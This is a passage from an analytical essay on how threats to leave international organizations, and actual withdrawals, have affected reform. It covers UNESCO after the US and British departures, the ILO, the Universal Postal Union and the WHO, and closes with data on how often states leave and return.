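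Shultz confirmed the decision in a letter reprinted in *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO*, adding that sufficient reform in 1984 would have changed the American position. It is hard to believe that reform during that notice year would have changed Newell's position, at least, because he had written in the December 1983 memo that the United States could not change UNESCO substantially by remaining a member. In his 1989 study *The UNESCO Case*, Imber also doubted that any evidence would have persuaded Washington, and thought twelve months was too short for such sweeping complaints.

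American officials had also sent mixed signals before the notice, and UNESCO officials could reasonably wonder what more Washington wanted. In November 1983 the head of the US delegation called the General Conference the least politicized in recent memory and "a clear plus for the U.S." The National Commission reported that none of the 83 American embassies and consulates that answered a State Department survey had recommended leaving.

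When the United States left UNESCO, its credits exceeded what it owed, largely because of currency gains in the previous budget. UNESCO said it would pay the American share of a $79.6 million surplus, about $20 million, even though the United States was no longer a member.

### Britain's year of notice

When the United States gave notice, Britain reviewed its membership and decided to stay for the time being and press for reform. In May 1984 it put a paper with specific proposals before the Executive Board. Timothy Raison, the minister for overseas development, told Parliament that November that the government had sought "reforms but not the reconstitution of UNESCO" (Hansard, 1984). He complained of inefficiency, too much politics and obscure programmes, and repeated these complaints in *1985 Statement on UK Withdrawal from UNESCO* (Raison, 1985).

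On 22 November 1984 the Foreign Secretary, Geoffrey Howe, announced that Britain would also give notice, and the formal letter followed on 5 December. Some Conservative MPs had urged this to keep open the option of leaving at the end of 1985. If Britain had waited for the General Conference in October 1985 before giving notice, it would have had to stay until the end of 1986. Raison promised to reconsider the decision towards the end of 1985 in light of progress.

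| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 28 December 1983 | 5 December 1984 |
| General Conference during the notice period | None | Sofia, October–November 1985 |
| Main aim | Management reform, different programmes and more protection for the Western minority | Management reform and clearer, less political programmes |
| Approximate annual dues | $43 million | More than £6 million |
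| Departure | 31 December 1984 | 31 December 1985 |

Britain had a better chance than the United States of getting what it wanted, because its demands were narrower and the General Conference would meet before its notice of withdrawal expired. But it had less to bargain with, since its dues were much smaller. Maarten Mourik, the Dutch ambassador to UNESCO, who coordinated the Western reformers, called Britain's list of demands "weak" beside the American one and feared that reform would stall if Britain was left to negotiate for both countries.

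Other governments gave Britain little support for leaving. Raison told MPs that none of the governments Britain had consulted wanted it to go, although all of them wanted reform (Hansard, 1984). The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain reported set to follow US suit and quit UNESCO* cited a report that the Foreign Office had failed to persuade its European Community partners to leave too. If that is correct, part of the government was planning for departure before the notice year began.

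On 5 December 1985 the British government announced that it would leave UNESCO. It said that Britain had worked hard for its proposals at the Sofia conference, but that the results "fall well short" of what would justify staying (Hansard, 1985). In the debate, Labour called the decision a "pathetic capitulation" to American pressure and alleged that a British diplomat had told the State Department about it before the Cabinet knew (Hansard, 1985).

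Raison and the diplomats seem to have sincerely tried to reform UNESCO, given the proposals they took to the Board and the Conference. It is less clear that the rest of the government wanted them to succeed. Ministers had promised to judge UNESCO's progress but published no standard it could meet, so they could always find that it had not done enough.

Singapore also left at the end of 1985. It objected mainly to the size of its dues, and its departure had little to do with the argument over the press.

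### Leave, or stay and reform?

Owen Harries, a former Australian ambassador to UNESCO who had moved to the Heritage Foundation, made the main case for leaving in the foundation's December paper. He argued that working from within had failed because it meant bargaining with people who had caused the problems, benefited from them and controlled the negotiations. He also cited the American departure from the International Labour Organization in 1977, which some officials hoped to repeat. He wrote that the United States had announced its decision and would invite contempt if it backed down. Newell added that losing a quarter of its money would force UNESCO to set priorities.

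The main objection to withdrawal was that the United States would lose its vote. Jim Leach, a Republican congressman, said in TIME's *UNESCO Farewell* (1984) that it was hard to see how "an empty chair" would protect American views. Mourik thought that if the United States wanted structural changes, it was only logical to wait for the 1985 General Conference. Israel, which relied on American support in UNESCO, also argued against leaving.

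Others thought the United States had never properly tried to reform UNESCO from within. Leonard Sussman of Freedom House, an American group that had long criticized the new information order, said some 15 years of American apathy had helped produce the faults the government now attacked. The National Commission complained that the government had often filled its delegations with political appointees who knew little about UNESCO, while the Soviet Union sent experienced negotiators. Sussman also doubted the comparison with the labour organization, because UNESCO gave Americans scientific data and contacts they would miss. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, had concluded that these benefits justified staying.

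The events of 1984 support Harries's view that threatening to leave was useful. Even opponents of withdrawal agreed that the notice had done more than years of complaint to make UNESCO consider reform. But every concession came while the United States was still a member, so the events do not show that it had to carry out the threat. Extending the notice by a year would have cost about $43 million in dues and let the General Conference vote on the reforms before the United States left.

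Britain's experience is a partial test of that alternative. After giving notice, it stayed through a General Conference, asked for less than Washington, and still judged the results inadequate. But Britain negotiated after the largest contributor had gone. Western countries together paid at least 69 percent of UNESCO's budget, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UNESCO ponders a future without US*. They might have obtained more if they had agreed on one list of reforms and threatened to leave together. The American Newspaper Publishers Association had recommended something close to this. It wanted the United States to stay or, if it had to leave, to do so with a number of like-minded members. In his memo, Newell had instead advised against explicitly encouraging others to follow, partly to reassure France, which hosted UNESCO and wanted no more departures.

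## What changed at UNESCO after the departures

When the United States and Britain left, UNESCO lost more than a quarter of its dues. Its budget shrank at once, but its management changed little until a new director-general took office, almost three years after the United States left.

### The budget

American auditors returned to UNESCO in 1991. GAO's *UNESCO Status of Improvements in Management, Personnel, Financial, and Budgeting Practices* (1992) gives their calculations of how fast the regular budget had grown, excluding the effects of inflation and exchange rates. Their rates are yearly averages from one two-year budget to the next, so the last column of the table applies each rate twice when compounding them.

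| Budget period | Average annual real growth | Real level (1984–85 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–85 | 7.9% | 100 |
| 1986–87 | −14.3% | 73 |
| 1988–89 | −2.2% | 70 |
| 1990–91 | 2.3% | 74 |
| 1992–93 | 1.8% | 76 |

By 1990–91, UNESCO's budget was about 26 percent smaller in real terms than in 1984–85. This figure applies each of GAO's real growth rates twice, once for each year of a two-year budget. Applying each rate once would give a fall of 14 percent, but GAO's growth rates not adjusted for inflation confirm the larger figure. When each is applied twice, they turn the $374.4 million budget of 1984–85 into the $445 million that members approved for 1992–93.

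The first budget after the departures fell by 27 percent in real terms, close to the share of dues UNESCO had lost. The remaining members seem to have cut the budget to fit the money that was left instead of paying more themselves.

The American complaint about growth before 1985 also had some substance. GAO's figure of 7.9 percent a year was higher than the State Department's own estimate, although the methods differed.

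UNESCO's budget grew again in 1990–91 because pay and benefits, which made up about 60 percent of it, rose faster than inflation. UNESCO follows the UN's common pay scales and does not count such increases as real growth, so by its own method the budget had not grown. GAO also compared UNESCO with the FAO and the ILO, to which the United States still belonged. From 1988 to 1993, UNESCO's budget grew by an average of 0.6 percent a year and the FAO's by 0.7 percent, while the ILO's shrank by 1 percent. So once UNESCO had absorbed the loss of dues, it was no more frugal than the agencies the United States had stayed in.

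The United States still sent observers to UNESCO meetings and gave it about $4 million in 1990–91, mainly for science. The State Department had planned to put the $47 million it would save into similar work through 18 other agencies, but the National Academy of Sciences found that no single body could replace UNESCO's science programmes. American scientific and educational groups later complained that the substitutes got too little money, according to *UNESCO Membership*, a report for Congress (McHugh 2003). The United States did not recover its share of UNESCO's old budget surplus. In November 1991 UNESCO calculated that it owed Washington only $60,000, after deducting unpaid dues for 1984 and other items.

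### Management before and after 1987

M'Bow remained director-general until his second term ended in November 1987, and GAO found very little management reform before then. A panel the State Department had set up to monitor UNESCO concluded that nothing significant would change under his leadership.

UNESCO did make a few improvements, however. In 1986 it adopted stricter planning criteria, began evaluating the impact of some programmes, explained inflation more clearly in its budget and settled on a constant exchange rate, according to a timeline in *UNESCO Management Reforms Since the United States Withdrawal* (Conahan 1992), a senior GAO official's testimony to Congress. The Executive Board had called for better evaluation and clearer budgets in October 1984, while the United States was serving its year's notice, so the threat to leave probably had some delayed effect. But the changes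 left M'Bow's personal control of the secretariat largely intact.

His successor, the Spanish biochemist Federico Mayor, almost immediately began to delegate decisions on hiring and spending, and in 1988 he created the post of deputy for management. GAO checked 104 staff appointments and transfers from 1991 and found that the responsible managers, not the director-general, had made 102 of them.

Mayor also narrowed the programme. The 1984–85 budget had added $13 of new activities for every dollar it cut. Between 1988–89 and 1990–91, UNESCO reduced the number of activities it funded from 2,041 to 1,354. An activity is the smallest unit of its work, such as a seminar or a book. UNESCO gave its activities new codes in each budget, so staff could have hidden old ones under new names. GAO compared the two budgets by computer, read several thousand spending lines and found no sign that they had.

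The 34 percent fall in the number of activities overstates the change, because many of those that UNESCO dropped were tiny. Four on disarmament had received less than $3,000 each. But UNESCO also concentrated more of its money in the largest subprogrammes. In education, the five largest took 64 percent of the sector's budget in 1990–91, up from 45 percent, and in science the five largest took 67 percent, up from 39 percent.

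The Executive Board took oversight more seriously. It commissioned detailed studies of personnel policy, financial rules and field offices, and in 1990 it began to check what the secretariat did about the external auditor's advice. Of 18 recommendations in the latest audit, the secretariat had carried out ten and found alternatives for three. Some of the recommendations dated from 1983 or 1985. In 1991 the Board agreed to create a small group of financial experts to examine the budget, after rejecting similar proposals three times since 1984.

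UNESCO introduced a new staff appraisal system in November 1990. Mayor complained that under the old one, "indulgence had become the rule and truth the exception." GAO's *UNESCO Improvements in Management Practices* (1993) reports that by early 1993 UNESCO had rated about three-quarters of its staff under the new system and dismissed eight of the 11 people who received the lowest grade.

Other weaknesses persisted. About 73 percent of the staff worked in Paris in 1991, almost the same proportion as in 1984. Since 1986 UNESCO had evaluated the impact of only 8 percent of its activities, often superficially. In one case, evaluators spent two weeks judging 12 years of work by a regional research centre. The personnel office was supposed to monitor consultants' contracts, but 42 percent of the contracts were missing from its records.

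The secretariat could fix some of these problems by itself. Within eight months it had carried out or made good progress on eight of GAO's 12 recommendations, including one for a single database of temporary staff. It made much less progress on moving work out of Paris, partly because member states disagreed about how much should move. Members also had little interest in restraining a fund that paid for projects their own governments requested. The fund's proposed budget for 1994–95 rose from $15 million to $25 million, although the secretariat did not evaluate the projects.

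### The information programme

GAO did not examine whether UNESCO's programmes were politically biased. McHugh reports that UNESCO never took final action on the new information order, but that was already the case in 1984.

After the departures, UNESCO shifted toward promoting press freedom. In 1989 its members adopted a communication strategy that emphasized the free flow of information. Two years later UNESCO helped organize a meeting of African journalists in Windhoek, Namibia, who issued a declaration calling for an independent and pluralistic press. The UN later made the declaration's anniversary World Press Freedom Day. By 2000 the State Department was listing press freedom among the goals it shared with UNESCO. In 2001 Schaefer, then at the Heritage Foundation, wrote that UNESCO had moved much closer to American positions since 1984, but still thought membership was not worth the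 cost.

### Why UNESCO changed

The loss of money explains UNESCO's smaller budget but not most of its management reforms. The budget fell most in 1986–87, when little else changed. UNESCO made its large cut in activities in 1990–91, when the budget was growing slightly. Members had told the secretariat in 1986 to concentrate on priorities, perhaps because money was short, but UNESCO still had more than 2,000 activities in 1988.

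M'Bow's replacement fits the timing much better. But the departures may also have influenced members' choice of a new head. Newspapers reported in 1987 that other Western governments might leave if M'Bow won a third term, which gave members a strong reason to choose someone else. If so, the threat of further exits did more to reform management than the loss of American and British dues. M'Bow had already led UNESCO for 13 years, though, and might have lost anyway.

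UNESCO also wanted the United States back. In 1991 it invited GAO to examine it, although GAO had no authority to audit it, and gave the auditors all the information they asked for, whereas in 1984 it had withheld personnel files. Its quick response to the 1992 recommendations fits that aim. An offer to rejoin may therefore give a government some influence even after it has lost its vote, provided the body believes the offer.

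The end of the Cold War better explains the change in the programme. In October 1988 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted that his country was responsible for an "exaggerated ideological approach" at UNESCO. Developing countries that wanted more control over the news then lost their most powerful ally. Mayor's management reforms could not have caused this change in Soviet policy, and the American departure had little to do with it.

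### The returns, and the return of old problems

In 1984 the United States said that sufficient reform could lead it to rejoin. In June 1993 the State Department recommended rejoining at the next General Conference, in October 1995. That November President Clinton wrote to Mayor that UNESCO had made great progress but that the United States could not afford to return.

Britain returned in 1997. Robin Cook, the new Labour foreign secretary, explained the decision that May, less than two weeks after taking office, by pointing to UNESCO's importance and Britain's wide international links. Labour had opposed the withdrawal in 1985, so the change of government probably mattered more than anything UNESCO had done recently.

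UNESCO's management was deteriorating again. GAO's *UNESCO Reforms and Budgets* (2003) describes problems that UNESCO and its auditors identified between 1998 and 2000. Managers had broken the personnel rules and appointed too many directors, and staff had failed to follow financial procedures. Programme plans listed meetings and publications instead of results. UN inspectors found that internal oversight had too few staff and got too little attention from management.

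The attempt to move work out of Paris had left UNESCO with many field offices that were small, overlapping or ineffective. By 2000 it had 70 field locations, 38 of them opened since 1990. GAO had urged UNESCO in 1992 to decide what work belonged in the field before moving any there, but members had not agreed on this.

Mayor remained director-general until November 1999, so a reforming leader was not enough to make the changes last. As early as 1990, the Executive Board had criticized him for proposing 13 senior appointments without following normal hiring procedures. GAO had warned in 1993 that the reforms would need long-term commitment, and Mayor's deputy for management retired that spring. The American refusal to rejoin in 1995 may also have weakened the incentive to continue the reforms, but GAO's audit does not establish that.

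Reform revived when Koichiro Matsuura of Japan succeeded Mayor. An ambitious review followed the change of leader, as it had at the WHO under Brundtland. UNESCO cut the number of director-level managers by almost half, resumed competitive promotions, closed 22 field offices and created an internal oversight service. GAO judged in early 2003 that many of these reforms were still at an early stage, with more than 900 of the oversight service's recommendations unresolved, including about 300 that were over a year old.

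President George W. Bush took the United States back into UNESCO on 1 October 2003. He had announced the return a year earlier in a speech seeking UN support over Iraq, which suggests that diplomacy influenced the timing. The House voted 279 to 145 against removing the money for UNESCO, but a Senate committee deleted it on the grounds that UNESCO had not reformed.

The two returns did not depend closely on UNESCO's performance. In 1995 the United States praised the reforms but stayed out. Britain returned while management was getting worse, and the United States followed when a second round of reform had only begun. A secretariat that expects a member's return to depend on that member's domestic politics has less reason to keep making difficult changes.

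### Regular and voluntary money by 2003

By 2003, members had held UNESCO's regular budget at $544 million for six years. GAO found that, after inflation, the 2000–01 budget was almost equal to the 1984–85 budget. This seems to contradict the earlier audit, which showed the budget 24 percent below its 1984–85 level in 1992–93. Growth in the 1990s cannot account for the difference, because the budget rose 22 percent in nominal terms between 1992–93 and 2000–01, and inflation of 2 percent a year would have offset most of that.

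Exchange rates are the likely explanation, as in the earlier dispute over UNESCO's growth. The 1992 audit corrected for the strong dollar of 1984–85, while the later one describes an adjustment only for American and French inflation. Without the exchange-rate correction, the inflation figures in the 1992 audit would put the 1992–93 budget only about 8 percent below that of 1984–85. Modest growth over the following eight years could have closed most of that gap. The 1992 method is a better guide to what UNESCO could buy in Paris, so its regular budget probably did not fully recover from the departures during those years.

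UNESCO's total resources grew considerably, however, because of voluntary contributions. GAO reported that these rose eightfold after inflation, to about half of UNESCO's resources by 2000–01. The rise must be measured from a starting figure well below the one in GAO's 1984 audit, which put planned voluntary funds for 1984–85 at roughly $230 million. Eight times that would be more than $1.8 billion, far above UNESCO's entire resources in 2000–01. The later audit counted donations actually received, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

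Much of the new money came from Brazil, which paid UNESCO to run programmes there. Delegates from some member states told GAO that earmarked money might not support the General Conference's priorities.

The return of the United States also raised the question of who would benefit from its dues. If the budget stayed at $544 million, the United States would pay $60 million a year and other members would save the same amount. At $610 million, it would pay $67 million and they would save $34 million. Members chose $610 million for 2004–05, so the return of the largest contributor ended the nominal budget freeze that Washington had favoured.

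### The breaks since 2011

UNESCO admitted Palestine as a full member in October 2011. American laws from the early 1990s prohibit funding for any UN agency that does this, so the Obama administration stopped paying dues, although it wanted to remain in UNESCO. The United States owed 22 percent of a regular budget of about $326 million a year (Congressional Research Service, 2014), or roughly $72 million. It lost its vote in the General Conference in 2013 because it had not paid.

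The first Trump administration announced in 2017 that it would leave UNESCO, and did so at the end of 2018. After Congress allowed funding to resume, the Biden administration rejoined in 2023 and promised to pay more than $600 million in arrears. In July 2025 the second Trump administration gave notice again, objecting to Palestine's membership and to what it called "divisive social and cultural causes." Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* gives the departure date as 31 December 2026.

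None of these measures removed Palestine, and the secretariat had no power to remove it. Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's director-general in 2025, said the United States gave the same reasons for leaving as it had seven years earlier, even though political tensions had receded, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025).

UNESCO had meanwhile made itself less dependent on American money. It sought more voluntary contributions from governments and private donors, and these doubled under Azoulay, according to The Brussels Times' *UNESCO had expected US withdrawal, but still regrets it*. The American contribution, $75 million a year, had fallen to 8 percent of UNESCO's total budget. UNESCO said in July 2025 that it was not considering layoffs.

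The 8 percent figure understates UNESCO's dependence on the United States, which still owes 22 percent of the dues. Voluntary contributions cannot always replace that money. Azoulay acknowledged that UNESCO would have to find other funding or its work would be affected.

The absences also gave China a chance to gain influence. *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) reports that by 2020 China was the largest contributor to UNESCO's regular budget and was increasing its voluntary contributions. Some of that money supported education projects in Africa with Chinese institutions and cultural work connected to China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. In 2025 the White House cited pro-China bias as a reason for leaving, but leaving again gives up the vote the United States could use to oppose that bias.

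## Other threats and departures: the labour, postal and health organizations

The United States has also given notice to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the Universal Postal Union and the World Health Organization (WHO). It left the ILO in 1977 and returned in 1980. It stayed in the postal union after members agreed to change the rates it disliked. It left the WHO in January 2026, complaining that the organization had not reformed.

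### The ILO, 1975–80

The ILO sets international labour standards and checks whether countries follow them. Each member sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference, two for the government and one each for workers and employers, and all four vote independently. In the 1970s the American worker delegate came from the AFL-CIO, the main union federation. Its president, George Meany, thought the Soviet Union had too much influence in the ILO.

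In 1970 the new director-general of the International Labour Organization appointed a Soviet official as one of his assistants, and Congress held back American dues. Four years later the organization's conference condemned Israel for racism and violations of union rights, by 224 votes to none with 122 abstentions, although no expert body had examined the charges. When the conference admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer in June 1975, the American delegates walked out.

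The AFL-CIO then refused to support any payment of dues until the government gave the two years' notice of withdrawal that the ILO's constitution required. Labor Secretary John Dunlop set out for President Ford the arguments on each side in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for Economic Affairs (Seidman) to President Ford* (1975). Notice might make the ILO more willing to reform, and the United States could cancel it at any time. But other members might think it was a bluff, or stop listening to a country that was leaving. Ford approved, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger sent the letter in November 1975. It made four complaints, which the ILO had partly addressed by the time the United States returned.

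| American complaint | What had changed by 1980 |
|---|---|
| Governments controlled many worker and employer delegates | A secret ballot let these delegates vote against their governments unseen |
| The ILO overlooked abuses in some countries, especially communist ones | It criticized Czechoslovakia and agreed to investigate the Soviet Union and Poland |
| The conference condemned countries without a proper inquiry | It failed to pass a new resolution against Israel in 1978, but had made no constitutional reform by 1979 |
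| Political disputes crowded out labour questions | The 1979 conference was calmer, with fewer attacks on Israel |

Almost none of this happened during the notice period. In early 1976 the American envoy, Laurence Silberman, toured allied capitals asking for support and got a cool reception. In June 1977 the conference considered a rule to screen out political resolutions that bypassed the ILO's procedures. Delegates voted 134 to 2 in favour, but 219 abstained, so the rule failed for lack of a quorum.

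That October about eighty governments promised to help keep political disputes out of the ILO. Kissinger's successor, Cyrus Vance, and the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to give the organization more time. The AFL-CIO, the US Chamber of Commerce and the new labor secretary, Ray Marshall, wanted to leave, and President Carter sided with them. Williams (2020), in *The Will to Develop Isn’t Enough*, a history based partly on White House papers, concludes that domestic politics decided the matter. Beigbeder (1979), in *The United States’ Withdrawal from the International Labor Organization*, cites press reports that Carter needed support for an energy bill and the Panama Canal treaties. Beigbeder also notes that the United States stayed in UNESCO and the WHO, whose members had passed similar resolutions against Israel.

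The United States had paid a quarter of the ILO's dues, and its departure left a gap of $42.3 million in a two-year budget of $169 million. The ILO cut $36.6 million and appealed to members for the rest. Thirty governments gave about $1 million more than it had asked for. Beigbeder reports that the ILO abolished 110 posts, while Williams reports that it dismissed 230 employees.

Francis Blanchard, the director-general, did much to bring the United States back, with help from European governments and Japan. He got the secret ballot through the Governing Body, campaigned quietly against another resolution on Israel and promised to hire more Americans for senior posts. In 1979 Marshall changed sides and recommended rejoining, with the backing of the AFL-CIO and the Chamber. A White House briefing paper warned that supporters of reform would feel "betrayed" if Washington kept asking for more.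 In February 1980 Carter said that the ILO had taken steps on all four complaints (Carter 1980, *International Labor Organization Statement on the U.S. Decision To Rejoin the Organization*).

The ILO is better evidence than UNESCO that carrying out a threat can work, because most of the concessions came after the Americans had left. Blanchard would probably not have tried so hard if the ILO had not lost a quarter of its income. But the majority was also weaker by 1979. Egypt's peace with Israel had divided the Arab governments, and developing countries were quarrelling over their own economic programme. Some of the concessions were also limited. A secret ballot protects a delegate who disagrees with the government, but it cannot create an independent union in a country that allows only one union. The ILO had long tolerated this problem. In 1927, for example, it accepted worker delegates from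 Mussolini's Italy.

### The Universal Postal Union, 2018–19

The Universal Postal Union (UPU), a UN agency with 192 members, regulates international mail. When someone mails a small packet abroad, the sender's post office keeps the postage and pays the foreign post office a fee to deliver the packet. Members set these fees, called terminal dues, and gave developing countries better terms. Supply Chain Dive, a trade publication, reported that the UPU counted China as a developing country.

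Suppose the US Postal Service spends $3 delivering a packet from China to a customer in Ohio, but the Chinese post office has to pay it only $1.50. The Postal Service loses $1.50 and has to recover it from somebody else. A seller in Chicago might pay $4 in domestic postage to reach the same customer. If the flight from China costs $1 per packet, the Chinese seller's total is $2.50, so sending the packet from China costs less than sending it from Chicago.

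Members, not the secretariat, had set these rates at their 2016 congress in Istanbul, so the United States had to persuade other members to change them. On 17 October 2018 it gave a year's notice of withdrawal, but said it would stay if they solved the problem.

UNESCO's full membership did not meet during the American year of notice in 1984, but the postal union's members called an extraordinary congress, only the third in the union's history. By June 2019, 128 of them, the two-thirds required, had voted by post to hold it in Geneva that September. Peter Navarro, the White House trade adviser who led the American delegation, credited a year of talks with the union's leaders, according to Post & Parcel's *UPU member countries reject option B on remuneration rates*.

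A US-backed plan to let countries declare their own rates failed in the main vote by 78 to 57, with nine abstentions, according to CEP-Research's *UPU members reject US-backed option to shake up terminal dues* (2019). NALC, the American letter carriers' union, reported that the United States, China and a group of European countries then worked out a compromise, which about 30 countries helped to amend. The congress adopted it by acclamation on 25 September.

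Under the compromise, countries can phase in their own rates, based on what they charge for domestic mail. UPU's *Factsheet* (2019) explains that a cap on yearly increases protects online sellers and buyers from sudden jumps. In the example above, China's $1.50 fee would rise in steps. The United States could start setting its own rates in July 2020. It withdrew its notice on 10 October 2019, a week before the notice would have taken effect.

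The threat was believable because leaving would have given the United States much of what it wanted. Outside the union it could have charged foreign post offices whatever it liked, and each would have needed a new arrangement with it. But the threat also caused problems at home. Before the congress, the Postal Service had to warn its contract customers that it might not be able to honour their rates after 30 September.

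### The WHO, 2020–26

The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948 it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice. According to Beigbeder, no other member did so. The first Trump administration gave notice in July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and President Biden cancelled it in January 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and the US government declared it complete on 22 January 2026.

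CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) gives three reasons for leaving: the WHO had mishandled the pandemic, had failed to adopt urgently needed reforms, and could not show its independence from the "inappropriate political influence" of member states. No reform could undo the WHO's conduct in 2020. The complaint about influence was almost the opposite of a complaint about drift, since Washington objected that the staff listened too much to some members, presumably China above all. To address it, the WHO would have had to make its secretariat harder for governments to control.

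The United States stopped funding the WHO and withdrew all its personnel, rather than using the notice year to negotiate as it had at the ILO and the postal union. It also left without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* puts the debt at $278 million, while Stobbe and Shastri (2026), in *After 78 years as a founding member, U.S. fully withdraws from WHO*, put it at over $130 million, close to a single year's dues. The WHO says the withdrawal is incomplete until the United States pays, and the State Department said it would not pay before leaving.

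The United States had supplied about a fifth of the WHO's operating budget. The WHO cut its planned 2026–27 budget of $5.3 billion by $1.1 billion, also about a fifth. The match is partly a coincidence, because other donors were reducing their contributions too. But as at UNESCO in 1986, the remaining members mostly let the budget shrink. Lin (2026), writing for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports that the WHO merged 76 headquarters departments into 34 and lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had at the start of 2025, or about a quarter. In September 2026 its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, denied that it was in crisis and said there would be no new round of cuts, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026).

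Nobody has replaced the American money. The 20 percent rise in dues that members approved in May 2025 is worth at most about $230 million over two years. China promised an extra $500 million over five years at the same assembly, but Lin reports that there was no trace of payment 17 months later. Even if China pays in full, $100 million a year is about a fifth of what the United States would have provided. China has also put forward a candidate, Song Li, to succeed Tedros.

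The WHO is now smaller, but it does not seem to have changed in the ways Washington asked. It merged departments mainly to save money, and having fewer departments does not make it more independent of governments. Think Global Health's *WHO Elections* argues that members cannot reshape the WHO without confronting its internal structure, its rules on partnerships and its growing operational role.

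That debate has moved to the election of the next director-general. Seven candidates were due to meet member states in Geneva on 18 and 19 November 2026 and take questions on what they would change (Cullinan, 2026, *Are WHO Member States Ready For Fundamental Change?*). At UNESCO, most of the management reform came with a new executive head. If the same happens at the WHO, the United States will have given up its vote in choosing that head.

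The United States has meanwhile been seeking separate agreements with individual countries. Lawrence Gostin, an expert on international health treaties, doubts that it will get more than a couple of dozen, or that China, where many new viruses first appear, would sign one (WDEF, *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*).

### Why the outcomes differed

The postal union had the easiest demand to meet. It concerned one set of prices, members could settle it with one decision, and everybody could see whether they had. The complaints against the ILO were much broader, but Blanchard could answer most of them with specific steps, such as a secret ballot or an investigation. The WHO was asked to show that it was independent of political influence, and it is hard to think of a vote that would have shown this.

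A narrow demand can still fail if members dislike it enough. The American proposal to screen ILO resolutions in 1977 would have changed only the conference's rules, but it would have deprived Arab governments of a way to condemn Israel, and communist governments helped them block it. After the United States left, continuing to refuse did more harm to the other members, because the ILO had to cut its aid projects in developing countries. At the postal union, exporters faced higher postage but could adjust gradually, and countries that receive more packets than they send stood to gain from higher delivery fees.

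The executive heads of the ILO and the postal union both worked to keep or bring back the United States, their largest member, although its quarrel was really with other governments. They could arrange talks and suggest compromises but could not supply the votes, which came partly from governments with their own reasons for wanting change, including the 57 that voted for the American postal plan. Some WHO members may also have wanted reform in 2025, but the United States was withdrawing the people who could have organized them.

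The United States also accepted partial success more readily in some cases than in others. At the postal union, it accepted a slower version of its plan a day after losing the vote. It rejected the eighty governments' promise about the ILO in 1977, then accepted incomplete reforms in 1980, once American unions and employers were satisfied. At the WHO, a new president had already cancelled one notice of withdrawal on taking office, without any reform in return. In 2025, members could reasonably have concluded that waiting for the next American election would serve them better than trying to satisfy the current government.

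## What the record of all threats and departures shows

Almost all the departures described so far were American or British, and people remember them partly because they were unusual. Two political scientists, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, have collected every case they could find of a country leaving an international organization since 1914. In their data, leaving appears to be rarer and less final than one would guess from the famous cases, and it seldom seems to bring deep reform by itself.

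### Counting exits

Each international organization keeps its own records, so von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, searched news databases to find which states had left which organizations, and filled gaps from archives and other sources. They counted only formal organizations, which have a founding treaty, at least three member states and a secretariat. The standard academic list contains 534 of these. The definition excludes the Paris climate agreement and the UN Human Rights Council, so the data omit some well-known American exits.

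The record included 488 exits from these organizations by 2022. In 387 cases a country chose to leave, and in the other 101 the remaining members suspended it. According to Good Authority, almost 70 percent of suspensions followed coups, seriously flawed elections or other setbacks for democracy and human rights. Countries with large economies, oil or alliances with regional powers were less likely to be suspended for these setbacks.

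Member states withdrew from international organizations only three or four times a year worldwide. Five out of six organizations had no withdrawals. The annual number has not risen in recent decades, even though there are now more organizations.

Some states withdrew for reasons other than protest. Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia left a central European trade body in 2004 because they were joining the European Union. Canada left three organizations in the early 2010s, including the UN's tourism agency, after passing an austerity budget. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas classify about two-thirds of withdrawals as attempts to negotiate change.

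### Why governments leave

Countries are more likely to withdraw when their preferences have moved away from those of other members. In *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book "Exit from International Organizations"* (Khan 2025), Vabulas said the two researchers measured this mainly by how countries vote at the UN. A government with unusual views has more to complain about and fewer allies who might help it change the organization from inside.

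Countries that are losing power relative to others are also more likely to leave. A declining country can expect a worse bargain later, so it has a reason to force a decision now, while a rising one can wait.

Countries with populist leaders have not left international organizations at a higher rate than others, though those leaders may complain about them more loudly. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no consistent link between nationalism and withdrawal either, but Choi (2022) concluded that nationalism does matter.

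They also did not find that countries are more likely to leave organizations with strong enforcement powers. If drift by secretariats drove countries out, the bodies with the most delegated authority should lose the most members, but researchers disagree about whether they do. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations*, argue that a body's authority has always influenced decisions to withdraw. Dijkstra and Ghassim later found no relationship. The evidence on preferences is firmer.

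Some governments leave an international body because it is doing its job. Burundi left the International Criminal Court in 2017 after the court began investigating human rights abuses there, and the Philippines left in 2019 after the court began examining President Duterte's war on drugs. Vabulas says governments that carry out a threat to leave are often trying to escape accountability. A secretariat that gave way in such cases would fail the other members.

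### Return and reform

About half of the countries that withdraw eventually come back. An earlier study, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), gave a figure of 40 percent. Any such figure is provisional, because countries that left recently have had little time to return.

They can also take a long time. The United States withdrew from 12 organizations between 1919 and 2011 and rejoined six of them.

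| Organization | Announced exit | Returned | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization | 1975 | 1980 | 5 |
| Interpol | 1950 | 1958 | 8 |
| International Coffee Organization | 1993 | 2005 | 12 |
| International Exhibitions Bureau | 2001 | 2017 | 16 |
| UNESCO | 1983 | 2003 | 20 |
| International Council for the Exploration of the Sea | 1919 | 1971 | 52 |

The median gap is 14 years, long enough for a secretariat to change its leader and most of its programme without American input.

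A country can return to an organization that has not reformed. The 2024 study classified economically powerful members' withdrawals by whether the country returned and whether the organization reformed. South Africa, for example, left the FAO in the 1960s as other African countries moved to punish it for apartheid. It rejoined an unreformed FAO in 1993 because South Africa itself had changed.

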